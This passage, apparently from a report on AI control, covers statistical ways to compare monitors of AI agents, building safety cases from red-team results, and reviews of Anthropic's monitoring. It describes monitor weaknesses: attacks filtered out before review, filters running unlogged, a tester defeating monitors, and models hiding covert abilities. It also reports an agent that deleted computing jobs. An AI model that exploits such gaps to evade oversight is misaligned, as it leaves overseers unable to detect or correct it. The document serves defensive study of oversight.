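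A company that has both monitors would do better to switch from A at 2% to B at 5%. That also lowers usefulness by 0.9 points but cuts the risk to 0.04, so it is worthwhile once H exceeds about 11V. Repeating the calculation for each step along the frontier shows which setting is best for each ratio of H to V. This leaves out reviewers' time and again assumes a 1% chance of one attack.

| Cost of a successful attack, as a multiple of V | Best arrangement |
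|---:|---|
| Below 1.25 | No monitoring |
| 1.25 to 7.5 | A at 1% false alarms |
| 7.5 to 11 | A at 2% |
| 11 to 54 | B at 5% |
| 54 to 2,250 | B at 10% |
| Above 2,250 | Weaker model does every task |

Managers don't need to agree on an exact figure for the harm, because anyone who puts it between 12 and 50 times V would choose B at 5%. Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of check, in which an analyst tries the whole range of plausible values and sees whether the best choice changes.

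Doctors have used a similar method, decision curve analysis, since 2006. A doctor or patient names the lowest probability of disease at which they would want treatment (*Decision curve analysis*). Someone whose threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer is willing to accept nine unnecessary biopsies for each necessary one. The threshold sets the weight of a false alarm, and analysts then plot the net benefit of each test over a range of reasonable thresholds. These curves can also cross, and Talluri and Shete (2016) noted in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* that no summary measure was readily available for choosing between tests in that case.

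How much weight to give harm depends on p, which a control evaluation doesn't measure, and some companies will be reluctant to guess it. But their choice of monitoring arrangement still implies a judgement about it. A company that has both monitors and could afford more reviewers, but stays with A at 2%, is acting as if pH were less than about 0.11V. It is better to work out that figure and ask whether anyone believes it.

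### One score for the whole curve

Researchers often want to summarize a whole curve with a single number. Accuracy, the share of tasks that the monitor classifies correctly, is a particularly bad choice. If one task in 100,000 is an attack, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight. Accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three machine learning conferences the paper surveyed.

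A better-known summary is the area under the curve of detection rate plotted against false alarm rate. This area is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) explains the measure's appeal by noting that a curve lying strictly above another is better at every threshold and also has the larger area.

When curves cross, one monitor can have the larger area because it performs better at settings nobody would use. Joining the measured points for A and B with straight lines gives an average detection rate of about 93% for A and 96% for B. Most of B's advantage comes from false alarm rates above 10%, where reviewers would have to open more than 10,000 honest pieces of work a year. If testers count only false alarm rates up to 5%, the averages are about 66% for A and 59% for B, and if they count rates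 up to 10%, the averages are almost equal.

The statistician David Hand made a deeper objection, which Flores and colleagues repeat. The area under the ROC curve implicitly averages over different assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the distribution of the classifier's own scores determines how much weight each assumption gets. Comparing two monitors by this area can therefore mean judging them by different standards. Flores and colleagues prefer to average losses only over the range of assumptions that decision-makers find plausible.

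Hypervolume is a similar summary calculated directly from the safety and usefulness measurements. Testers choose a reference point that is worse than the results they care about, draw a rectangle from it to each measured point, and calculate the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three or more measures, the area becomes a volume. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) notes that, with a suitable reference point, a set of results always scores higher than any set it dominates. No other commonly used score for a single set is known to have this property.

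But when the curves cross, which arrangement scores higher can depend on which of several sensible reference points testers choose. Suppose they set it at a safety of 0.60, the figure without monitoring, and a usefulness of 77%, the lowest in their tests of A and B. Measuring usefulness in percentage points, the hypervolume is 0.83 for A and 0.80 for B. If they lower the reference usefulness to 50%, which the company would get from the weaker model alone, the hypervolume is 10.6 for A and 11.3 for B.

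*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* describes a similar reversal and reports no consensus on where to put the reference point when the decision-maker has no clear preference. A common rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses, puts the point a tenth of the range beyond the worst values on the combined frontier. Under this rule, A wins by about 1%, and B's 1% setting adds nothing to its score because that setting's safety is below the reference point.

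Researchers can reasonably use hypervolume to track progress over many experiments if they fix the reference point beforehand, but it is a poor way for a company to choose a monitor. The 2020 review gives an example from software testing, where developers want to run as much of a program's code as possible at low cost. One collection of test plans scored better than a second on eight common measures, including hypervolume. But a developer who needed to run all of the code would have chosen the second collection, which could do it at a cost of 450 units instead of 500.

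### Testing the difference

Before choosing B for its higher detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, the company should check that the difference isn't due to chance. Suppose A catches 425 of 500 attacks, or 85%, and B catches 450, or 90%. If the testers used a separate set of 500 attacks for each monitor, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.041.

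B's advantage is 5 percentage points, give or take 4.1, so it could be less than one point.

The testers can do better by having both monitors score the same 500 attacks. Some attacks are easy for any monitor to catch and some are hard, and with shared attacks this variation affects both results alike. Miller gives the general formula for two averages with standard errors SE(A) and SE(B) and a correlation r between their scores:

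paired error² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B).

Miller describes the improvement as free, since even unrelated models tend to find the same questions difficult.

Suppose the monitors disagree on 45 of the 500 attacks, with B alone catching 35 and A alone catching 10. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √((45/500 − 0.05²) / 500) ≈ 0.026,

so the advantage is 5 points, give or take 2.6. The McNemar test for paired results uses only the disagreements. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, so a split of 35 to 10 is strong evidence for B. The 455 attacks on which the monitors agree don't affect the test.

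Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. They advised against the exact version, which textbooks recommend for small samples, because it misses too many real differences. They preferred a small correction to it, called the mid-p test. In a study of 161 cancer patients, 65 had a complete response before an extra course of treatment and 75 had one after it. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the mid-p test gave 0.035.

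Repeating runs can also help testers detect smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of 164 programming problems. The difference between them has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem, about 8 if it does, and between 2 and 4 if it also averages several answers to each problem. For monitors whose scores vary from one reading to the next, testers could have each monitor read every attack several times and record how often it flags it.

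Shared attacks create a problem, however, because each monitor should face a red team that has adapted to it. If the red team designed all 500 attacks to get past A, B's 90% is weak evidence of how B would do against an agent that knew B was watching. The paired test would measure the difference precisely, but only for attacks that an agent facing B would have no reason to use. Mixing attacks designed for A with attacks designed for B would make the test fairer, but half of the attacks each monitor faced would still be designed for the other.

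A reasonable compromise is to share the tasks and the harms but not the attacks. For each task, the red team prepares one attack against A and another against B, with equal effort, and the testers compare the two results. Difficult tasks still tend to be difficult for both monitors, so pairing still has some benefit. If the monitors' results differed on 75 tasks instead of 45, the margin would be 3.4 points, between the 2.6 for shared attacks and the 4.1 for separate samples. Fully shared attacks are better suited to quick preliminary checks, such as whether a small change to a monitor's instructions warrants a new round of red-teaming.

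Even when two monitors clearly differ in detection, the test may not show that one is safer. If 40% of missed attacks succeed, the referee would record 30 successful attacks against A and 20 against B. If these results are treated as separate samples, the difference in risk is 2 percentage points, give or take 2.7, so B might not be safer. The testers can reduce the margin to about 1.6 points by estimating the difference in risk as 0.4 times the difference in detection, but only if they know the 40% figure well and it is the same for both monitors.

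### The best of many variants

A blue team usually compares more than two monitors. It may try dozens of instructions and thresholds and keep whichever scores best. That best score is probably too high, for the same reason as a red team's best score on practice tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If 20 variants each had a true detection rate of 85%, and the testers tried each on its own set of 500 attacks, the best would appear to detect about 88%. The company would think it had reduced the risk per attack from 0.06 to 0.048, when the risk was still 0.06.

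*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models reused the same 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so the models had many chances to accept a change that scored better only by luck.

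A paired test such as McNemar's doesn't solve this, because its error rate holds only for one variant, chosen beforehand and tested on new material. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several variants before testing, or reusing the questions, removes that guarantee. In their experiments, stricter rules for accepting changes also didn't reliably produce better final versions.

They found that they could report the gain honestly by scoring the original and final versions on 64 questions not used in the selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. In a control evaluation, the referee can make the same comparison on the scoring tasks, provided the red team first adapts to both the new monitor and the old one. Adapting to both also removes the advantage the new monitor gets from facing attacks designed for the old one.

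*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates choosing the best option from estimating how good it is. The winner's curse matters more for decisions that depend on the estimate. If several variants cost the same and the company only needs to pick one, it loses nothing by picking a variant that scored highest by luck but is as good as the rest. If it is deciding whether to pay for a new monitor, it needs to know how large the improvement is, and an inflated estimate could lead it to pay for a worthless change.

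### When the red teams differ

Comparing monitors from separate studies is harder, because each monitor may have faced a different red team. A monitor that detects 90% of a weak team's attacks may be worse than one that detects 80% of a strong team's.

Ratings can put such results on a common scale if the studies have some monitors or red teams in common. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each competitor has a strength γ. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula:

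P(i beats j) = γ(i) / [γ(i) + γ(j)].

The odds that i beats j are therefore the ratio of their strengths. Chess Elo ratings use the same model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

Suppose monitor D detects 80% of a strong red team's attacks, or odds of 4 to 1, and monitor E detects 90% of a weak team's attacks, or 9 to 1. We can't tell from these results alone which monitor is better. But if the weak team also attacks D, and D detects about 92% of its attacks, or 12 to 1, then D is stronger, with odds 12/9 times E's against the same team. The model predicts that E's odds against the strong team would be 4 × 9/12 = 3 to 1, a detection rate of 75%. D leads E by about 50 Elo points even though its original detection rate was 10 percentage points lower. With more monitors and teams, a computer finds the ratings that best fit all the results. In 2026 researchers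 applied ratings of this kind to AI attackers and monitors.

The ratings are comparable only if every monitor has the same false alarm rate, since a monitor could otherwise gain points by flagging more work. The researchers also need a rule for scoring attacks that fail without being caught, because neither side has clearly won in those cases.

A single rating also hides how a monitor or red team does against particular opponents. Wang makes this objection to rankings of language models, where one number per model mixes the comparison a reader cares about with results against all the others. Ten monitors and ten red teams produce 100 results, which can't all be recovered from 20 ratings. A monitor might do well against most teams but fail badly against one that has found a flaw in it. Its rating would drop only a little, but an agent that found the same flaw would exploit it every time. A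 company should therefore look for results far below what the ratings predict, and still base its safety estimate on the most successful red team.

### Whether the frontier is the right target

All these methods assume that a better safety-usefulness frontier means better protection. The essay *the changing north star of ai control* casts doubt on this by comparing control research to interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Many interpretability researchers worked on tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and judged them by how accurately the parts could reconstruct the original. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a more pragmatic approach. According to the essay, the team had lost much time improving reconstruction scores without getting closer to its real aim. The essay warns that frontiers could mislead control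 researchers in the same way.

The running example shows that response time can outweigh the choice of monitor. Suppose the agent keeps attacking until the company withdraws it, and reviewers recognise every flagged attack. With A at 2% and immediate withdrawal, the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.146, as calculated earlier. B at 5% looks much better on the curve, since only 4% of attacks succeed uncaught instead of 12%. But if investigation and legal review give the agent five more attempts after its first catch, the probability that it succeeds is

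0.04/0.94 + (0.90/0.94) × (1 − 0.96⁵) ≈ 0.22.

The company would be safer with the worse monitor and a faster response. A comparison based on a single attack would miss this. Provost and Fawcett acknowledged that their own method has a similar limitation in tasks such as watching accounts for fraud, where it matters how soon an alarm comes and one event depends on another.

This is a good reason to change what the safety axis measures, but not to abandon the frontier. Testers can include the company's response in the game's rules, let the red team make a series of attempts, and measure the probability that any of them succeeds before the agent loses access. The company can then compare spending on a better monitor with spending on staff who can withdraw an agent at night. Testers have to measure the response time in drills, because withdrawing an agent may take much longer in practice, even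 if the written procedure calls for it within an hour.

A better frontier may also fail to make companies safer because of how they make decisions. Redwood Research separates improvements to the frontier from increases in a developer's "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. Better monitoring helps directly if the developer gets as much safety as it can for the usefulness it gives up. But a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may choose whatever satisfies them, even if it does little for safety. In that case, Redwood argues, people who want safer deployments also have to consider how easy a measure is to explain and verify, and who is likely to support it.

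## Arguing from the test to a real deployment

The safety of 0.88 in the running example comes from one red team's attacks on one set of test tasks. To rely on that figure for real work, the company has to argue that its agent, tasks and monitoring will be close enough to those in the test. Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

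A safety case starts with one specific claim. The company might say that if its agent attacks once in the next six months, while doing its present kind of work, the chance that it succeeds uncaught is at most 15%. That is the upper end of the interval around the measured 12%. The company then breaks this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something that people can check. The control evaluation shows how often the red team succeeded. To get from there to the agent, the company also has to show that:

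- the attackers in the test were at least as able as the deployed model;
- the test tasks resemble the real ones;
- the monitoring runs as it did in the test;
- someone acts on alarms in time.

### Evidence for the four claims

The claim about the attackers is the hardest to prove. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), the red team should be better than the deployed model at getting past the monitoring, but there was no known way to demonstrate this reliably. The company can instead point to the red team's advantages. Its members can revise a failed attack, whereas an agent that fails will often get caught, and they can also have information and tools that the agent lacks. The checks on elicitation described earlier show whether the team used these advantages well. In 2026 a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took the place of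 an AI model inside Anthropic and defeated its monitors with modest effort, but METR (2026) judged that this would be very hard for current models.

This claim fails if the agent carries out a kind of attack that the red team never produced. The company can look for an earlier sign of failure by giving each new version of the agent the red team's old tasks and instructions. If the new version succeeds more often than the old attackers did, with no extra help, those attackers were too weak to represent it.

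To show that the test tasks resemble real ones, the company can draw them from its own records and use copies of its own files and tools. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) found that tests simulated on the target's own tasks predicted safety with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for a test run elsewhere. However, the target was itself a test environment. An error of ten points could mean the company's real safety is 0.78.

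The company can check for a mismatch between the test and the deployment by counting alarms. At a false alarm rate of 2%, an honest agent should set off about 167 a month. If reviewers receive 400, the work has probably changed since the test. A normal count shows only that the monitor still flags ordinary work about as often as it did in the test. The count could stay normal even if the agent had gained access to a new database that made a harmful act much easier to hide.

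Some harms depend on people as well as tasks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a model that tries to manipulate a company's employees. The test participants must then be at least as susceptible to manipulation as the most susceptible employee, since the model could choose its target. If the company can't show this, it can try to show that its safety margin is wide enough to cover the difference.

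The third claim can fail if the company deploying the agent cuts back on monitoring to save money. Suppose the live monitor reads only a random quarter of the agent's work. It then flags 0.25 × 0.70 = 17.5% of attacks, and safety falls to 0.67, close to the 0.60 without monitoring. An attack spread over many pieces of work would be easier to catch, because the monitor would have several chances to read part of it.

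The most direct evidence comes from regularly sending harmless mock attacks through the live system and recording how much work the monitor reads. A lack of alarms can also be a sign of failure. Reviewers in the running example receive about eight alarms a day, so if the monitor is working, a day with none should occur about once in 3,000 working days.

Anthropic missed a failure of this kind for eleven months. Its filters against biological misuse blocked nothing in about 133 million exchanges from outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. In another case, an agent outside Anthropic's automated monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out from the damage. *Anthropic's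 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, adds that Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

Outside reviewers can also look for such gaps. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a 2026 review. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

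Finally, an alarm has to lead to action before the harm becomes permanent. In the running example, the monitor reads work before anyone uses it. Anthropic's main form of monitoring is reviewing transcripts after the agent has acted. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relies on this monitoring mainly for actions that it can reverse or whose harm is small compared with the benefit of learning that the model is misaligned.

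Suppose the company in the example also read work afterwards, and half of the flagged attacks could no longer be undone by the time a reviewer saw them. If 40% of those attacks worked, they would add 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.14 to the 0.12 chance that an attack succeeds uncaught. The chance of lasting harm from an attack would be 0.26, even though the detection rate was still 70%.

The evidence for this claim comes from the response-time drills described earlier. A growing backlog of unread alarms, or a drill that takes longer than the attack would, is a sign that the claim has failed.

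### From red-team effort to yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full safety argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attackers are people who want the assistant's help to cause large-scale harm, rather than the model itself. The example goes further than a control evaluation by converting the red team's results into an amount of harm per year.

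The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with separate classifiers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to these requests, and a grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The results are plotted as a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

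Banning red-teamers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer measures that safeguard separately. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account. Whenever the first team does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds that delay to the first team's time. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to cover longer attempts.

The next step is to estimate whether the delays would stop anyone. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the probability that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. Then

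risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. Experts supply a, D, f(t), and p(t) without the assistant. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities help them estimate p(t) for the unprotected version.

The red team's results supply the remaining piece. If users of the unprotected assistant make Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get the same r requests past the safeguards. The model assumes that

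p(protected) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(unprotected) at time r/Q.

In other words, the safeguards make the same progress take longer.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Half give up after 60 days and half after 120. The red team finds that getting a day's worth of requests past the safeguards takes an extra day, so a person gets as much done in 120 days with the protected assistant as in 60 days with the unprotected one.

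| Time spent | Success without the assistant | Success with the unprotected assistant | Success with the protected assistant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | – | 0.2% | – |
| 60 days | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 120 days | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

The expected number of successful attempts per year is 10 × (0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.4%) = 0.025 without the assistant, 0.2 with the unprotected assistant and 0.06 with the protected one. The protected assistant therefore adds 0.035 successes a year, compared with 0.175 for the unprotected one. A developer whose limit was 0.05 added successes a year could release the protected assistant.

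That conclusion depends on how well the red team represents real attackers. If real attackers needed only half as much extra time as the red team, linear interpolation between the points in the table puts the added risk at about 0.08, which would take the assistant over the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent. The developer hires them for their technical record, pays them large sums for success, and gives them at least as much information as an attacker would have. Red-teamers must have no stake in the company that might tempt them to fail.

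Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, although they think a developer can choose figures that make all of them err on the side of caution. They assume that:

1. nobody succeeds in less than two weeks;
2. the number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over the year;
3. the attempts are independent;
4. the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
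5. people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards;
6. people make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

The fifth is doubtful because a person who keeps meeting refusals would probably concentrate on the few requests that matter most, and so spend less time evading safeguards than the model predicts. The second and fourth leave out the possibility that the assistant encourages more people to try. In the invented example, doubling the number of attempts with the protected assistant would lead to 0.12 successes a year and raise the added risk from 0.035 to 0.095. Independence is hard to defend if one person can publish a way past the safeguards for everyone else to use.

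Clymer and colleagues deal with that last problem by requiring the developer to keep testing after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. They chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, a month is soon enough. The yearly risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because people in the middle of an attempt still need time to finish.

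This works only for slow harms, and Clymer and colleagues leave for future work those that take a few days. A company monitoring an AI agent usually has to deal with faster harms, which is harder. A novice may need months to do serious damage, but an agent with access to the company's systems can delete the company's data with one command.

### How Anthropic tested its monitoring

The Mythos Preview report describes a real monitoring system. Two monitors, both using the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read transcripts from Anthropic's internal use. One is given only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, while the other is also given what the agent was responding to. Their coverage ranges from all transcripts for some common kinds of agent traffic to a small fraction of a percent for others. A second stage filters their alarms, and researchers review about 50 transcripts a week.

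Anthropic tested the monitors on several collections of attacks. An early version of the second monitor flagged 70% of 69 attacks in which Mythos Preview had achieved the harmful goal. A later version, which reasons in writing before answering, flagged 93%, but the share of ordinary internal traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging more of everything. A reader would need the detection rates at equal false alarm rates to tell how much.

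Results varied a good deal between collections. The monitor that sees only the agent's writing flagged 96% of a set of attacks that Anthropic had selected for stealth, but only 72% of a set of artificial examples of malicious reasoning. The METR tester's best strategy against the other monitor almost always escaped both versions. An average over these collections would mean little because, as noted earlier, an attacker can choose which attack to use.

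The second stage removes about 95% of the alarms from the monitor that sees both sides, so an attack can set off the monitor without ever reaching a person. To test this, Anthropic placed five attack transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four reached researchers. With only five transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. If the monitor flags 93% of attacks and the second stage passes on 80% of those, people would see about 74% of all attacks, but the ends of that range give 35% and 90%.

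Real incidents showed the same weakness. The monitor flagged two occasions when Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted many computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass either one on. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not tested the system end to end with transcripts written to defeat it, and had not evaluated how well its investigations work once people notice something. These gaps matter most for the claims about running as tested and acting in time.

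Anthropic's argument also relies significantly on the model not knowing the system's weaknesses, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. Anthropic's evidence is that Mythos Preview and earlier models didn't name the known weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. The test is sensible, but a model could know more than it reveals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

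Another step in the April argument is that a model which attacks at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitoring several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability 1/n, the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack. Anthropic pointed out that for large n, the model still has about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. But more than half of that 63% is the chance that it never attacks. Among models that do attack, about 58% would attack exactly once, and that share would be higher if the probability of attacking were lower. The step is therefore weak for a model that attacks rarely, though it is sound for one that attacks often.

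The August report divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims, with ratings such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". It treats reversible and irreversible harms separately, which a company has to do if it reads transcripts afterwards. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", and later attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

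Outsiders have had limited ways to check these arguments. METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A reviewer with only the written argument can find a bad inference but has to trust the company's detection rates.

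### When a result expires

A safety case covers a particular system, so the company should decide in advance which changes will invalidate it. The most obvious is a new model. Suppose a new agent hides its attacks better, so that the monitor flags 60% of them instead of 70%, and succeeds with 60% of the missed attacks instead of 40%. The risk per attack doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, even though the monitoring has not changed.

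Developers release models too often to repeat the whole evaluation for every minor update. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also applied to later models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. Such a scope is useful if its limits are measurable. The company in the example could extend its result to any new agent that does no better than the old one on the red team's tasks, and run a new evaluation for any agent that does better.

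A test result can stop applying when a model gets new tools, even if the model itself stays the same. An agent that gains access to company email can attempt harms that the red team couldn't try. Anthropic describes a related case in its April report. Its auditors failed to detect a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave in certain situations, because those situations didn't arise in the audit or in current internal use. Anthropic noted that a new tool could create them.

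Changes to the monitoring also make test results out of date, even when the changes are small or are improvements. Anthropic regularly adjusted its second-stage filters without measuring how this affected detection, so the four-out-of-five result applies only to the filters in place on the day of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. This probably catches more, but it may also give the reviewers more alarms than they can handle. If a case relies on the agent not knowing the system's weaknesses, a leak of those weaknesses also invalidates it.

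Since a company won't notice every relevant change, a result also needs an expiry date. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, partly because occasional testing requires extrapolating between tests.

### How far to trust the numbers

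Critics of quantitative safety cases worry that precise results hide how much of the input is guesswork. The example by Clymer and colleagues is open to this criticism because expert assessment is the only evidence for several of its claims, including the claim that the experts' own estimates are cautious. The final risk figure can't be more reliable than the experts' guess at how many people will try to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues call their example a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but maintain that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

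Part of their case is that readers can challenge a number. A reader who thinks twice as many people would make an attempt can change that input and see whether the result crosses the limit. Readers can't do this with a rating in words. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported "very low". This was cautious, but readers can't tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

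The arithmetic can also expose overconfidence. Suppose the company in the running example is 90% sure of each of the four claims. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Suppose also that the failure of any one would leave the company no better off than with no monitoring, when 40% of attacks succeed. Its estimate of the risk per attack should then be

0.66 × 0.12 + 0.34 × 0.40 ≈ 0.22,

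nearly twice the measured figure and well above the 15% in its safety case. The claims may not be independent, since a much more capable agent could undermine several of them at once. Depending on how far the failures overlap, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.23. More attack runs would narrow the interval around the 0.12 but would hardly affect this range.

A company could respond by making every input pessimistic. Clymer and colleagues warn that this risks "crying wolf" and burdening developers for no benefit, the same problem that arises when a red team gets every affordance at once. A better response is to give a range and say which claim contributes most to it. If doubts about response time account for most of the range, a few drills would narrow it more than another month of red-teaming.

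The precision the company needs depends on how it will use the result. If the chance of an attack during the year is 1%, and reviewers' time is left out, monitor A at a 2% false alarm rate is worth using when a successful attack would cost more than about 2.1 times the value of a year's work. Allowing for the doubts about the four claims raises that to about 3.3 times. A company that puts the cost at ten times the year's work should use the monitor either way. But a company that has promised a regulator to keep the risk per attack below 15% needs more precision, because whether it meets that limit depends on the figures it is least sure of.
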